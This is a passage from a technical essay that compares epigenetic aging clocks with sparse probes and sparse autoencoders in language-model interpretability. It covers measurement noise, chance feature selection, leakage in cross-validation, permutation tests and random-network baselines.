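Training minimizes this, and the minimum is at α = 0, where the clock ignores differences in health. A perfect clock would give an acceleration of zero to both a marathon runner and a dying patient of the same age. Its estimates would still predict deaths, since older people die more often, but no better than chronological age does.

Real clocks fall short of this, so their errors may still contain some of d. The errors also contain e, and the clock can't separate the two. Newediuk and colleagues advise against using highly accurate clocks to measure acceleration. Mei and colleagues go further in a 2025 commentary, arguing that the elastic net tends to discard the sites that differ between healthy and unhealthy people of the same age.

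A model's accuracy is also weak evidence of what its labels mean. In an earlier paper, *Fail-tests of DNA methylation clocks, and development of a noise barometer*, Mei, Blanchard and colleagues (2023) trained an elastic net to predict the population of the United States in the year each person was born. It worked very well with 151 sites, and a version with 149 sites predicted people's ages with a median error of 2.6 years. The population rose steadily, so it was close to a relabeling of birth year. A model can therefore predict a quantity accurately without any direct connection to it.

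### Measuring the same blood twice

Another difficulty is laboratory noise. Higgins-Chen, Thrush and colleagues (2022), in *A computational solution for bolstering reliability of epigenetic clocks*, used data from 36 blood samples that a laboratory had measured twice. The two ages that Horvath's 2013 clock gave for each sample differed by a median of 1.8 years and a maximum of 4.8. PhenoAge was the worst of the six clocks, with a median difference of 2.4 years and a maximum of 8.6. In a small trial, noise of this size could hide the effect of a treatment that lowered biological age by two years.

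Removing the noisiest sites before training helped only a little. Even after Higgins-Chen and colleagues discarded 80% of the sites, the largest differences for a retrained PhenoAge stayed above four years.

Averaging worked better. Suppose m sites carry the same information about age, and each has independent noise with standard deviation σ. If one site carries the whole weight W, it adds noise of size Wσ to the estimate. If all m sites share the weight equally, the noise is

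Wσ / √m

With 100 sites, that is a tenth as large. More than 40,000 sites on a standard array are strongly associated with age in blood, so many could be averaged. The 18 clocks that Higgins-Chen and colleagues examined use fewer than 2% of these, largely because of the elastic net's L1 penalty.

Higgins-Chen and colleagues therefore built clocks from principal components. A principal component is a weighted sum of all the sites, with weights chosen to capture as much of their shared variation as possible. The method has two steps:

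1. Compute the principal components of 78,464 sites in the training data.
2. Fit an elastic net to the components instead of the individual sites.

The new version of Horvath's clock used 121 of 4,280 components. Across the six clocks, more than 90% of repeated measurements agreed to within 1 to 1.5 years. For PhenoAge, the median difference between repeated measurements fell from 2.4 years to 0.6, and the maximum fell from 8.6 to 1.6. The improvement also held in two other sets of blood samples. Two of the researchers license clocks that use this technology to the company Elysium Health through Yale.

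Averaging can't remove errors that shift many sites together, such as a difference between two laboratory batches. It also doesn't improve every clock. *The Evolving Landscape of Clinical Aging Clocks*, a 2026 review, describes a study of older Americans in which principal components improved PhenoAge but made DunedinPACE, a clock for the speed of aging, less predictive. Clocks built from principal components are also no longer sparse, because every component uses all 78,464 sites.

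As a compromise, Patel and colleagues sorted 14,006 sites into 4,800 clusters with similar methylation patterns and trained an elastic net on the median of each cluster. The final clock uses 268 clusters, which contain 548 sites. When the researchers replaced 40% of all measurements with random values, its average error rose by no more than 21 months. A 71-site clock trained on the same people was kept small so that a laboratory could test its sites cheaply, but its error reached 80 months.

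### Measuring the same person twice

A clock can give the same answer for one blood sample every time and still change from morning to afternoon. Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks and Implications for Disease Prognosis*, compared the two kinds of stability in 18 clocks. They used the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance between repeats)

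Most clocks had reliability scores above 0.9 when a laboratory measured the same blood again. When researchers drew new blood from the same people hours or days later, after events such as a meal or a stressful test, most scored between about 0.4 and 0.7. The two kinds of reliability were almost unrelated across clocks, with a correlation of 0.02. Adjusting for the mix of immune cells in the blood, which the researchers had expected to help, lowered reliability for nearly every clock.

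Differences in the participants' ages may explain part of the gap. The ICC falls when people resemble each other more, even if the noise stays the same. If the variance between repeats is 1, the ICC is 0.90 when the variance between people is 9 and 0.67 when it is 2. The repeated blood draws came mostly from people in their late teens and twenties, who may differ less in how they have aged, while most of the repeated laboratory tests used blood from middle-aged and older people. Still, a study that measures people before breakfast at the start and after lunch at the end could mistake the effect of the meal for an effect of the treatment.

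*Five years of change in adult twins*, a 2024 study, found that principal-component clocks were also more stable over five years than the original clocks. This may be partly because they are more closely linked to chronological age, which rises by five years for everyone.

### Removing the selected sites

An epigenetic clock can leave out sites whose methylation tracks age better than that of the sites it selects. In 2023, Mei and colleagues trained an elastic net clock on Hannum's data, which cover 656 people, then deleted every site it had selected and trained a second clock on the rest. The second clock was slightly less accurate, but its sites individually tracked age better, on average, than those in the first.

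They conclude that change with age does not determine which sites a clock uses. That is correct for sites considered one at a time, but it is also normal in regression, where a site can be useful because it cancels noise in another site, as a neuron can in a sparse probe. The sites in the second set are individually better predictors of age than the clock's sites, but together they predict it slightly less well.

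The same explanation applies to a finding in the 2025 commentary. In the clocks that Mei and colleagues examined, 24 to 54% of the sites had weights whose sign was opposite to the site's change with age. For example, a site might gain methylation with age but have a negative weight, so that higher methylation lowers the estimated age. Haufe and colleagues' work on brain imaging predicts weights like these. Some of the mismatches may also be due to chance, since a site with almost no relation to age can appear to change in either direction. Such a weight is not evidence that methylation at the site slows aging.

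In another test, Mei and colleagues removed random sites that the clock had not selected. The selection began to change when only 2% were removed, and after 3 to 4% the new clocks lacked about 17 to 20% of the original clock's sites. They argue that true markers of aging shouldn't change when irrelevant sites are removed, and they attribute the changes to how the training procedure searches for a solution.

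The elastic net itself can't be the cause, however. Suppose the best set of weights, w, gives site j a weight of zero. Deleting site j leaves w available, with the same error and penalty. Deletion only removes options, so no better solution can appear. With an L2 penalty the best solution is also unique, so the selected sites must stay the same as long as the penalties do. The change that Mei and colleagues saw therefore probably came from choosing a new penalty strength each time, from new random splits of the data, or from stopping the search before it had finished. These causes make the selected sites look fragile but have little to do with biology.

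Patel and colleagues repeated the first kind of removal many times, deleting about 1,700 selected sites per round. The error grew slowly, and the clock did no better than a random model only after about 50 rounds and the loss of 88,007 sites. They also trained 100 clocks using only sites with a weak correlation with age (below 0.3 in absolute value) and no known role in binding proteins that control genes. These clocks had a median error of 3.77 years on the 665 new people, lower than that of Horvath's 2013 clock. With thousands of people to train on, weak signals at many sites add up to an accurate estimate. A clock's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that its particular sites matter in aging.

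### Clocks from random drift

One possible reason so many sites contain information about age is that random changes accumulate everywhere. Meyer and Schumacher (2024), in *Aging clocks based on accumulating stochastic variation*, showed that such changes are enough to build a clock.

One simulation started with 2,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 and added random noise to each up to 100 times. An elastic net was then used to estimate how many times noise had been added. It failed on new simulated samples, with a correlation of −0.05, because upward and downward changes were equally likely. When the simulation was repeated with every number kept between 0 and 1, the correlation was 0.99.

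The limits of 0 and 1 matter because a number that starts near 0 has little room to fall, so on average it rises, and a number that starts near 1 falls on average for the same reason. Methylation levels also stay between 0 and 1.

A more realistic version models how cells copy methylation. At each step, a methylated site stays methylated with probability E_m, and an unmethylated site gains a methyl group with probability E_d. The expected methylation level m then follows

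m_(t+1) = E_m m_t + E_d (1 − m_t)

If E_m is 99.9% and E_d is 0.1%, the level moves slowly toward 0.5:

m_t = 0.5 + (m_0 − 0.5) × 0.998^t

A site that starts at 1 has an expected level of 0.95 after 50 steps and 0.91 after 100. Each change is random, but the average over many cells follows this curve closely, so it can serve as a clock. If copying is less reliable, the clock runs faster. Sites that start at 0.5 can't serve as a clock because their expected level stays at 0.5.

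Meyer and Schumacher then tested this on human data. They took methylation levels from one fetal sample, simulated random changes with a different copying accuracy for each site, and trained a clock only on the simulated data. Its estimates for 11,146 real blood samples correlated with age at 0.72, compared with 0.85 for Horvath's clock.

In this simulation, "random" describes when a site changes. Sites may still differ from one another, because a site's copying accuracy may depend on its role in the cell. Meyer and Schumacher accept that their simulations don't rule out a programmed process of aging. A clock that measures random drift can still be useful, because if drift is faster in unhealthy people, the clock also measures something about health. Meyer and Schumacher's simulated clocks did give higher ages to smokers over time.

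### How much of a clock could be random?

Tong and colleagues tried to put a number on the random part. For Horvath's clock, they worked as follows:

1. Take the clock's 353 sites and measure how much each one differs between the youngest and oldest people in a set of white blood cell samples.
2. Simulate random changes at those sites, with larger differences making a change more likely, and each change going in the observed direction.
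3. Train a new clock on the simulated data.
4. Apply both clocks to real samples and divide the new clock's R² by the original's.

In one set of 1,148 samples, the simulated clock had a correlation of 0.64 with age and Horvath's had 0.74. Squaring these gives 0.41 and 0.55, a ratio of 0.75. The average ratio was 0.75 for sorted immune cells and 0.66 for whole blood. Zhang's later clock, which estimates chronological age more accurately, had a ratio of 0.90. PhenoAge, whose labels come from clinical measurements, had a ratio of 0.63.

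Tong and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that clocks for chronological age rely mostly on random change, while biological aging involves something more. The contrast between PhenoAge and Zhang's clock is clear, but the contrast with Horvath's clock is weak, because the whole-blood ratios for Horvath's clock varied by 0.11 between studies. The ratios also show how much accuracy a random process *could* produce, which may be more than it does produce. The simulation takes the size and direction of every change from real people, so it already includes the effects of any biological cause.

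They also report that the higher PhenoAge estimates of smokers don't come from faster random change. This seems to conflict with Meyer and Schumacher's result for smokers, but the two groups used different clocks and simulations, and both effects could be real.

### Clocks for health and survival

The best reply to these doubts is to stop using chronological age as the label. Second-generation clocks learn from measures of health or from the time until death. Patel and colleagues compared several clocks in 18,858 people from a Scottish study, of whom 1,517 died during the follow-up. The hazard ratio in the table shows how much the death rate rises when a person's age acceleration is one standard deviation higher, after adjusting for age and sex. The errors come from the separate group of 665 people:

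| Clock | Trained to predict | Median error (years) | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues' clock | Chronological age | 2.07 | 1.07 |
| Horvath's skin and blood clock | Chronological age | 2.82 | 1.05 |
| PhenoAge | Age based on clinical measures | 3.79 | 1.32 |
| GrimAge2 | Risk of death | 39.95 | 1.59 |

The two most accurate clocks barely predict who will die, while a high GrimAge2 score is associated with a 59% higher death rate. This fits the argument about perfect clocks. GrimAge2's error of 40 years should probably be treated with caution, though. The original GrimAge uses a person's actual age as an input, so such a large error may come from how the software was run. Smoking may explain some of GrimAge2's success at predicting deaths, since smoking clearly changes methylation and the comparison adjusted only for age and sex.

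A clock for survival can also be small. *Epigenetic Clocks*, a 2024 review, describes one with just 10 sites that are strongly associated with death from any cause. But predicting deaths in a large population is easier than recognizing illness in one person. In 2023, Mei and colleagues compared PhenoAge estimates for 806 patients with various diseases and 754 healthy people, and found no significant difference overall. They treated each of the six studies as one data point, so the test could have detected only a large and consistent difference.

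Other researchers try to choose sites that are more likely to have a causal role. CausalAge, from a 2024 study by Ying and colleagues, favors sites with genetic evidence of such a role, and Sehgal and colleagues list it among clocks with a mechanistic motivation. This evidence comes from Mendelian randomization, which relies on people inheriting genetic variants more or less at random. If a variant raises methylation at a site and its carriers also get a disease more often, methylation at that site may contribute to the disease. The conclusion fails if the variant affects the disease in some other way. And if the clock is still trained to predict chronological age, differences in health will still count as errors.

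Patel and colleagues limited their clock to sites where proteins that control genes attach to DNA. They linked its most stable sites to 267 genes, and the activity of about three quarters of these changed with age. However, at least half of all the genes near such protein-binding sites showed a similarly strong trend. The clock's hazard ratio of 1.07 also suggests that using sites with a plausible biological role doesn't necessarily produce a better measure of health.

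Mei and colleagues changed the weights instead. According to their 2025 commentary, a model without weights that point the wrong way separated patients from healthy people better but estimated age less accurately. We would expect this loss of accuracy if the old model had been suppressing signs of disease.

### Clocks and sparse probes point by point

The comparison below is an inference from the two sets of results, which the studies themselves don't draw.

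| | Epigenetic clocks | Sparse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates and samples | Over 470,000 sites and 656 people in Hannum's data | Up to a million SAE features and 1,024 texts in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests |
| Measurement noise | Two tests of one blood sample can differ by years | Two runs on one text give almost identical activations |
| Labels | Exact ages, which stand in for biological age | Exact for some properties, such as language, and doubtful for others, such as grammar |
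| Intervention | Researchers can't set chosen sites in a person and wait for the result | Researchers can set any neuron to any value |
| Rerunning | A person ages once | A model can process a text again with one word changed |

The gap in the first row is smaller than one might expect, since Hannum's data have about 700 candidates per person and the largest SAE has about 1,000 features per text. Both ratios leave a lot of room for chance matches. But text is usually cheaper to collect than blood, and a search through the neurons of a single layer has far fewer candidates. Gurnee and colleagues used 10,000 passages for "social security", and one layer of their largest model has 16,384 neurons, or about 1.6 per passage.

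Rewording a question for a probe is like drawing a second blood sample for a clock. The activations can change even though the meaning doesn't, and a probe whose answer also changes has the same weakness as a clock whose age estimate changes after a meal. Probes have no direct counterpart to the laboratory noise in clocks, so they don't need principal components to cancel it. In both fields, the most stable or accurate readout often uses far more units than the one that is easiest to interpret.

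The paradox of the perfect clock applies only to some probes. A perfect probe for French would detect what its user wanted, because the label is the property. But if a user wants to know when a model is guessing, a probe trained to detect wrong answers has a label that doesn't always match the property. The model may answer wrongly because its training data were wrong, and it may guess correctly. Training would penalize the probe for detecting a correct guess, just as it penalizes a clock for detecting good health.

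Probes have their greatest advantage in the last two rows. Researchers who test a diet or a drug measure whether it changes the clock's reading. To learn whether the clock's sites cause aging, they would have to alter the sites themselves and see whether the body ages differently. The equivalent experiment on a language model takes seconds, as when Arora and colleagues rescaled a single neuron.

The analogy also fails when a probe is moved to another model. A clock trained on one group of people can work on another because a CpG site is at the same place in almost everyone's genome. Neuron 500 in one model has no particular relation to neuron 500 in a separately trained one, so a probe usually has to be retrained for each model.

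A trained network also has no equivalent of time, because its weights stay fixed after training. Methylation at clock sites drifts for decades, which helps explain why tens of thousands of sites contain information about age. If many neurons in a network carry the same information, the cause must be the input or what the network learned. The closest equivalent to a clock based on random drift is a probe on a network with random, untrained weights. If that probe scores nearly as well as one on the trained network, the accuracy comes mostly from the text, and the trained network may have learned nothing about the property.

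## Can a small subset succeed by chance?

A small subset can succeed by chance in two ways. First, a feature may happen to match the labels of the examples a researcher collected, in which case it stops working on new examples. Second, in a very large dictionary, a feature may happen to point roughly along the direction the network uses for a property. That feature keeps working on new examples because its activations contain information about the property, but its success is poor evidence that the dictionary found the network's own features.

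The calculations below are illustrations. They treat features as independent random noise, which real features are not.

### Matching the examples by luck

Suppose a researcher has 100 texts, half of them French, and 16,384 features whose activations are pure noise. On n examples, the correlation between a noise feature and the labels roughly follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, which is 0.1 here. Most of the correlations are close to zero, but the researcher will pick the largest one. To estimate it, find the level t that one of the N features exceeds on average:

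N × P(|z| > t) = 1

where z is a standard normal variable. With N = 16,384, the probability has to be 0.000061, which gives t = 4.0. The best noise feature therefore has a correlation of about 4.0 × 0.1 = 0.4 with the labels. Its AUC is about 0.73 on those 100 texts and 0.5 on any others.

The level t grows very slowly with the number of features, while the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The table shows the best correlation for other cases, using the exact distribution instead of the bell curve:

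| Examples | Best of 16,384 noise features | Best of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

Collecting more examples helps much more than reducing the number of candidates. With very few examples, a perfect score is almost no evidence that a feature tracks the property. Suppose ten texts are French and ten are not. Sorting them by a feature's activation can put the two classes in 184,756 different orders, two of which separate the classes perfectly. Among a million noise features, about 11 would separate them perfectly by luck.

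In a real dictionary, the effective number of candidates is usually smaller than the dictionary's size, because many SAE features are zero on every text in a small dataset and others are nearly copies of each other. A subset therefore has fewer chances to succeed by luck than the full size would imply.

### Choosing features before cross-validation

Held-out data expose this kind of luck only if the researcher sets them aside before choosing the features. In tenfold cross-validation, the researcher splits the examples into ten parts (folds), trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each fold has been the test set. A common mistake is to pick the features using all the examples and then cross-validate only the final probe.

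If the folds have equal sizes and the same mix of classes, a feature's correlation with the labels is roughly the average of its correlations in the ten folds:

r = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₀) / 10

Suppose the researcher picks a noise feature because its correlation r across all ten folds is 0.4. The folds are interchangeable, so the expected correlation in each is 0.4, including the fold later used for testing. The feature will therefore seem to work on examples the probe never saw. If the researcher had picked it using only the first nine folds, its expected correlation in the tenth would be zero.

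The leak gets worse with more features. Suppose the researcher keeps the 20 best noise features and adds up their activations, reversing the sign of those that correlate negatively with the label. Each feature's class means differ by about 0.73 standard deviations, and the features' noise partly cancels in the sum. The separation is then √20 × 0.73, or about 3.3 standard deviations, which gives an AUC of Φ(3.3/√2) = 0.99. Cross-validating only the final step would give about the same AUC, even though the probe would do no better than chance on new data.

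This matters for Moghadasi and Ghaderi's study of GPT-2's mistakes, which seems to have ranked 24,576 features on all 300 prompts. The best of that many noise features would have an AUC of about 0.66, so chance can't explain their top feature's AUC of 0.839. But the 100 best noise features added together could exceed 0.99, so their AUC of 0.927 with 100 features is hard to interpret. The leak was probably much smaller than in the noise example, because their prompts were so similar that most features can hardly have varied.

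The safe procedure is to repeat the selection within each fold:

1. Set one fold aside.
2. Rank the features on the other nine folds and keep the best k.
3. Fit the probe's weights on the same nine folds.
4. Score the probe on the fold set aside.
5. Repeat for the other folds and average the scores.

Anything else the researcher chooses by looking at scores, such as the layer or the value of k, also belongs in the second step.

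### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures how well the whole procedure does by luck. The researcher shuffles the labels at random, reruns everything from selection to scoring, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

The smallest possible p-value from a permutation test is 0.048 with 20 shuffles of the labels and 0.0099 with 100. Each shuffled run has to repeat the feature selection. If a researcher selects features with the real labels and shuffles only afterward, any label information that leaks through the selection raises the real run's score but not the shuffled runs' scores, and noise can look highly significant.

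A quicker safeguard is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of features tested. Without this correction, about 819 of 16,384 noise features would appear significant. With 100 examples, a feature must have a correlation of about 0.45 to meet the corrected threshold.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous failure to correct for many tests. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods of the time found areas of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The paper reproduces the mistake with a BERT model whose weights are random. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, various components of the model's activations correlated with sentiment at a level that was statistically significant before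 correction. According to the paper, these weak correlations probably wouldn't survive a correction.

An ordinary shuffle can be too easy to beat, because it also destroys patterns that have nothing to do with the property. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers copy it into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position.

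The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, separately within each fold. All 50 probes in the main layers beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than position. Someone probing for French in a mixture of novels and speeches could similarly shuffle the labels within each type of text.

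### Lucky directions in a large dictionary

Held-out data and shuffled labels can't detect the second kind of luck. Suppose a model represents French along some direction v, and a dictionary contains 73,728 random directions, the same number as in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B. The cosine between two directions measures how closely they align, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In n dimensions, the cosine between two random directions roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√n.

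The residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between v and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√2,304 = 1/48. Among 73,728 random directions, one on average will have a cosine more than 4.2 standard deviations above zero. The closest direction to v would therefore have a cosine of about 4.2/48 = 0.09, so a random dictionary of this size would contain nothing that resembles v.

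But activations may not use all 2,304 dimensions. If they vary in only 50, the part of a dictionary direction that lies outside those 50 has no effect on how its activation varies, and only the part inside matters. The closest of 73,728 random directions then has a cosine of about 0.55 with v. (The bell curve would give 0.59, but it is less accurate in so few dimensions.)

Suppose French and other texts differ by three standard deviations along v, with equal noise in every direction. A probe on v has an AUC of 0.98. Along a direction whose cosine with v is c, the difference is 3c standard deviations. A probe on the closest random direction would therefore have an AUC of 0.58 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. It would do equally well on new texts, because the direction's alignment with v doesn't depend on which texts the researcher collected.

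The figure of 50 dimensions is an assumption. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounts for 78% of the variance in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, so the activations are far from filling the space evenly. But 50 dimensions would miss much of the variance. Delisle and Tan also found that SAEs with 64 active features left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained, depending on the model, and that reconstructions from 64 principal components did worse. The truth is probably between the two cases.

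Lucky directions also complicate a popular baseline, which compares the selected features with random subsets of the same size. Gao and colleagues used this baseline for the neurons that predict hallucinations. Beating a random subset shows that the selected features contain more information about the property than typical features do. But only the selected features had the advantage of being chosen as the best of thousands of candidates. To test whether the dictionary itself is useful, a researcher should compare the selected features with the best k features from a random dictionary of the same size.

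### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues ran a version of this test. They trained SAEs in the normal way and compared them with three kinds of SAE in which one part stayed random or nearly random:

- In the frozen decoder, the directions of the features are random and never change. Training adjusts only the rest of the SAE.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move a little but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
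- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what activates each feature. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

They scored the SAEs on reconstruction, sparse probing and causal editing. The probing tasks included professions, sentiment, languages and news topics. In causal editing, researchers change SAE features to alter one fact in the model's output, such as the country that Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone. The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

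| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 feature | Probing, 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, citing sparse probing scores of 0.69 for the baselines and 0.72 for the SAEs. They suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will inevitably correlate with a concept by chance.

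The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder, whose encoder was trained. A probe reads the encoder's activations, so it wasn't reading random features, and the comparison is less damning than it sounds. The frozen encoder is a better test of whether features with random weights can succeed by chance. It scored 0.64, and guessing gives 0.50, so it achieved about 60% of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. Most of a good one-feature score may therefore come from having so many candidates. With five features, the frozen encoder was 12 points behind the trained SAE.

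The headline figures also combine different baselines. The soft-frozen decoder was the best baseline for reconstruction and editing, and the frozen decoder was the best for probing, but no single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. Trained SAEs were significantly better at one-feature probing in 21 of 30 comparisons across two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. The other nine each used only three training runs and could easily have missed a real difference, so they don't show that the baselines were equally good.

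The interpretability scores are harder to explain away. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and another used it to predict which texts would activate the feature. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that at least one soft-frozen direction could reach a given concept's direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵, assuming that concept directions could lie anywhere in the 2,304 dimensions. With only 50 dimensions, the bound would still be under 1%. So a feature can have a convincing description even if its direction hardly moved from its random start.

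Their test on artificial data avoids some of these complications because the true features were known. They created 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the right number of features and the right sparsity. In one version, all the features were equally common. TopK, an SAE design that keeps a fixed number of features active on each input, found 99.9% of them. Another design, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 but still explained about 67% of the variance.

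In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. Three of the four SAE designs found only 7 to 9% of the features, while TopK found 43%. All four explained 71% of the variance, so that measure did not distinguish the SAE that found more features from the others. The SAEs found almost only the most common features. In this setup, the most common 7 to 9% of features produce about 50 to 60% of all activations, which helps explain how an SAE can miss most of the features and still reconstruct the data fairly well.

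Luck doesn't explain the features that the SAEs did find. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the closest one to a true feature would have a cosine similarity of about 0.33, far below the 0.8 that Korznikov and colleagues looked for. But an SAE may have no feature for a rare property, and a researcher probing for that property will then pick whichever feature comes closest.

These results show that a good benchmark score isn't enough to conclude that an SAE has found the model's own features. They don't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new SAE design and comparing them separately on each measure. The probe's predictions remain just as accurate, so a lucky feature may be enough for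 someone who wants to sort texts by language, but not for someone who wants to learn how the model represents French.

### Untrained networks

Another baseline, the counterpart of a clock built from random drift, replaces the language model itself with one whose weights are random.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. As in the previous study, a language model described each feature, and they checked how well the description identified the tokens that activate the feature. In many settings, features from the randomized models scored about as well as those from the trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell to about the level of guessing when every occurrence of a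 token got a new random vector, so the features depend on each token always having the same vector.

The features were different, though. In the randomized models, most responded to only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts. Simple features can get excellent scores because a description such as "the word *keys*" is easy to write and check. Heap and colleagues stress that they don't claim SAEs learn nothing from training. They also mention earlier work on chess, where SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. Useful concepts in chess may depend less on single tokens.

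*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. It uses the same p-value formula as a permutation test, but with B randomized networks in place of B sets of shuffled labels. In one experiment, probes predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences from each layer of BERT, using activations averaged over each sentence. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did their results differ significantly from those of probes on 100 randomized copies of BERT. For parts of speech, probes on BERT did significantly better than those on the randomized copies only in the middle layers.

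A random network can reveal sentiment because each word still has its own vector, and the average over a sentence retains traces of the words in it. A probe can learn that "wonderful" usually means a good review without any help from the network. If a sentence is easy to classify from its words alone, even a network that represents sentiment well will have trouble beating the baseline. The paper makes a similar point about parts of speech, which are largely readable from the token vectors before the first layer.

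These experiments used dense probes. A sparse probe would probably be less accurate than a dense one on an untrained network, because single units in such a network have not been trained to represent any property. The baseline for a claim about a few neurons should apply the same selection method and the same k to the untrained network.

Other kinds of randomization can be used to test narrower questions. Randomly rotating the activations keeps all the information but mixes the units, so it can show whether single units are special. This is similar to Gurnee and colleagues' test with random matrices. Randomizing only one block can show whether the information was already there before that block.

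### Control tasks

A powerful probe can also succeed by memorizing. Parts of speech are a good example, because a probe that recognizes individual words could learn the usual label of each one. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with labels that are random but consistent. They work as follows:

1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, drawn with the same frequencies as the real ones.
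2. Use that label wherever the word occurs, whatever its role in the sentence.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the random labels and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

Because each word keeps the same random label wherever it appears, a probe can do well on new sentences by memorizing words. An ordinary permutation test shuffles the labels separately for every occurrence, which rules out this strategy, so the test doesn't measure memorization.

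Hewitt and Liang tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate, but the large neural network can learn random labels nearly as well as real ones. Its accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Making the network much smaller barely reduced its accuracy, so most of its capacity was unnecessary.

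Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, slightly lower than one on the first layer, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4. On an untrained version of the model, the probe reached 96.3% with a selectivity of 20.6. The second layer's accuracy was only 0.3 points higher than the untrained model's, but its selectivity was 10.8 points higher, which suggests that the layer represents more than which word is present.

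*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. It tests a technique that prompts the language model to output the property, instead of training a separate classifier. The technique reached 74.48% accuracy on the random labels, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real ones. By this measure it would be the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, since activations contain the identity of each word, and a random label depends only on that identity.

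Selectivity is also easy to overinterpret. A probe for French that actually detects a topic could be highly selective, because random labels have no connection to the topic. Yet *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the model encodes the property being probed.

Control tasks are less important for sparse probes, which have little capacity to memorize. A linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B can usually fit any labels on up to 2,305 examples. A probe on five neurons has only five weights and a constant, although choosing the neurons adds some flexibility. There are about 2⁶³ ways to choose five of 16,384 neurons, so the choice alone could match roughly 63 arbitrary yes-or-no labels. Control tasks are also of little use for properties of whole texts. Texts rarely repeat, so memorizing their labels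 wouldn't help a probe on new ones, and a permutation test is the better check.

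## Would the same features be selected again?

Often they would not. Repeating the search with new examples or a retrained SAE can select a mostly different subset that predicts the property about as well. This matters little to someone who only needs predictions, but it undermines any claim to have found the one set of features for a property.

### Why equally good subsets differ

Many units carry nearly the same information, and a selection method has to choose among them using a limited sample. In the earlier example, the class means differ by 2 for unit 1 and by 1.9 for its near-duplicate, and their noise has a correlation of 0.95. With 20 texts in each class, the near-duplicate shows the larger difference in 16% of samples. If unit 1 has ten such near-duplicates, it shows the largest difference in only about 46% of samples. Selecting a near-duplicate instead of unit 1 lowers AUC only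 from 0.92 to 0.91.

The lasso often keeps only one of several correlated units, so changing a few examples can change which one it keeps. Ranking units individually is more stable in this respect, because near-copies get similar scores and can be selected together.

### Measuring overlap

Suppose two searches each select k of p units, and r units appear in both subsets. Some overlap would occur by chance. Each unit in the second subset has a probability of k/p of being in a random first subset, so random subsets share k²/p units on average. A chance-corrected index is

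overlap = (r − k²/p) / (k − k²/p)

It is 1 for identical subsets, 0 for the overlap expected by chance, and negative for less than that.

Antverg and Belinkov ranked 768 neurons by how much their average activations differed between singular and plural words. The top 100 for Spanish and the top 100 for French shared 70 neurons. Two random sets of 100 would share about 100²/768 = 13, so the index is (70 − 13) / (100 − 13) = 0.66. Rankings from the Gaussian method rarely agreed across languages. One likely reason is that its greedy search avoids near-copies of neurons it has already selected, which makes its choices more arbitrary.

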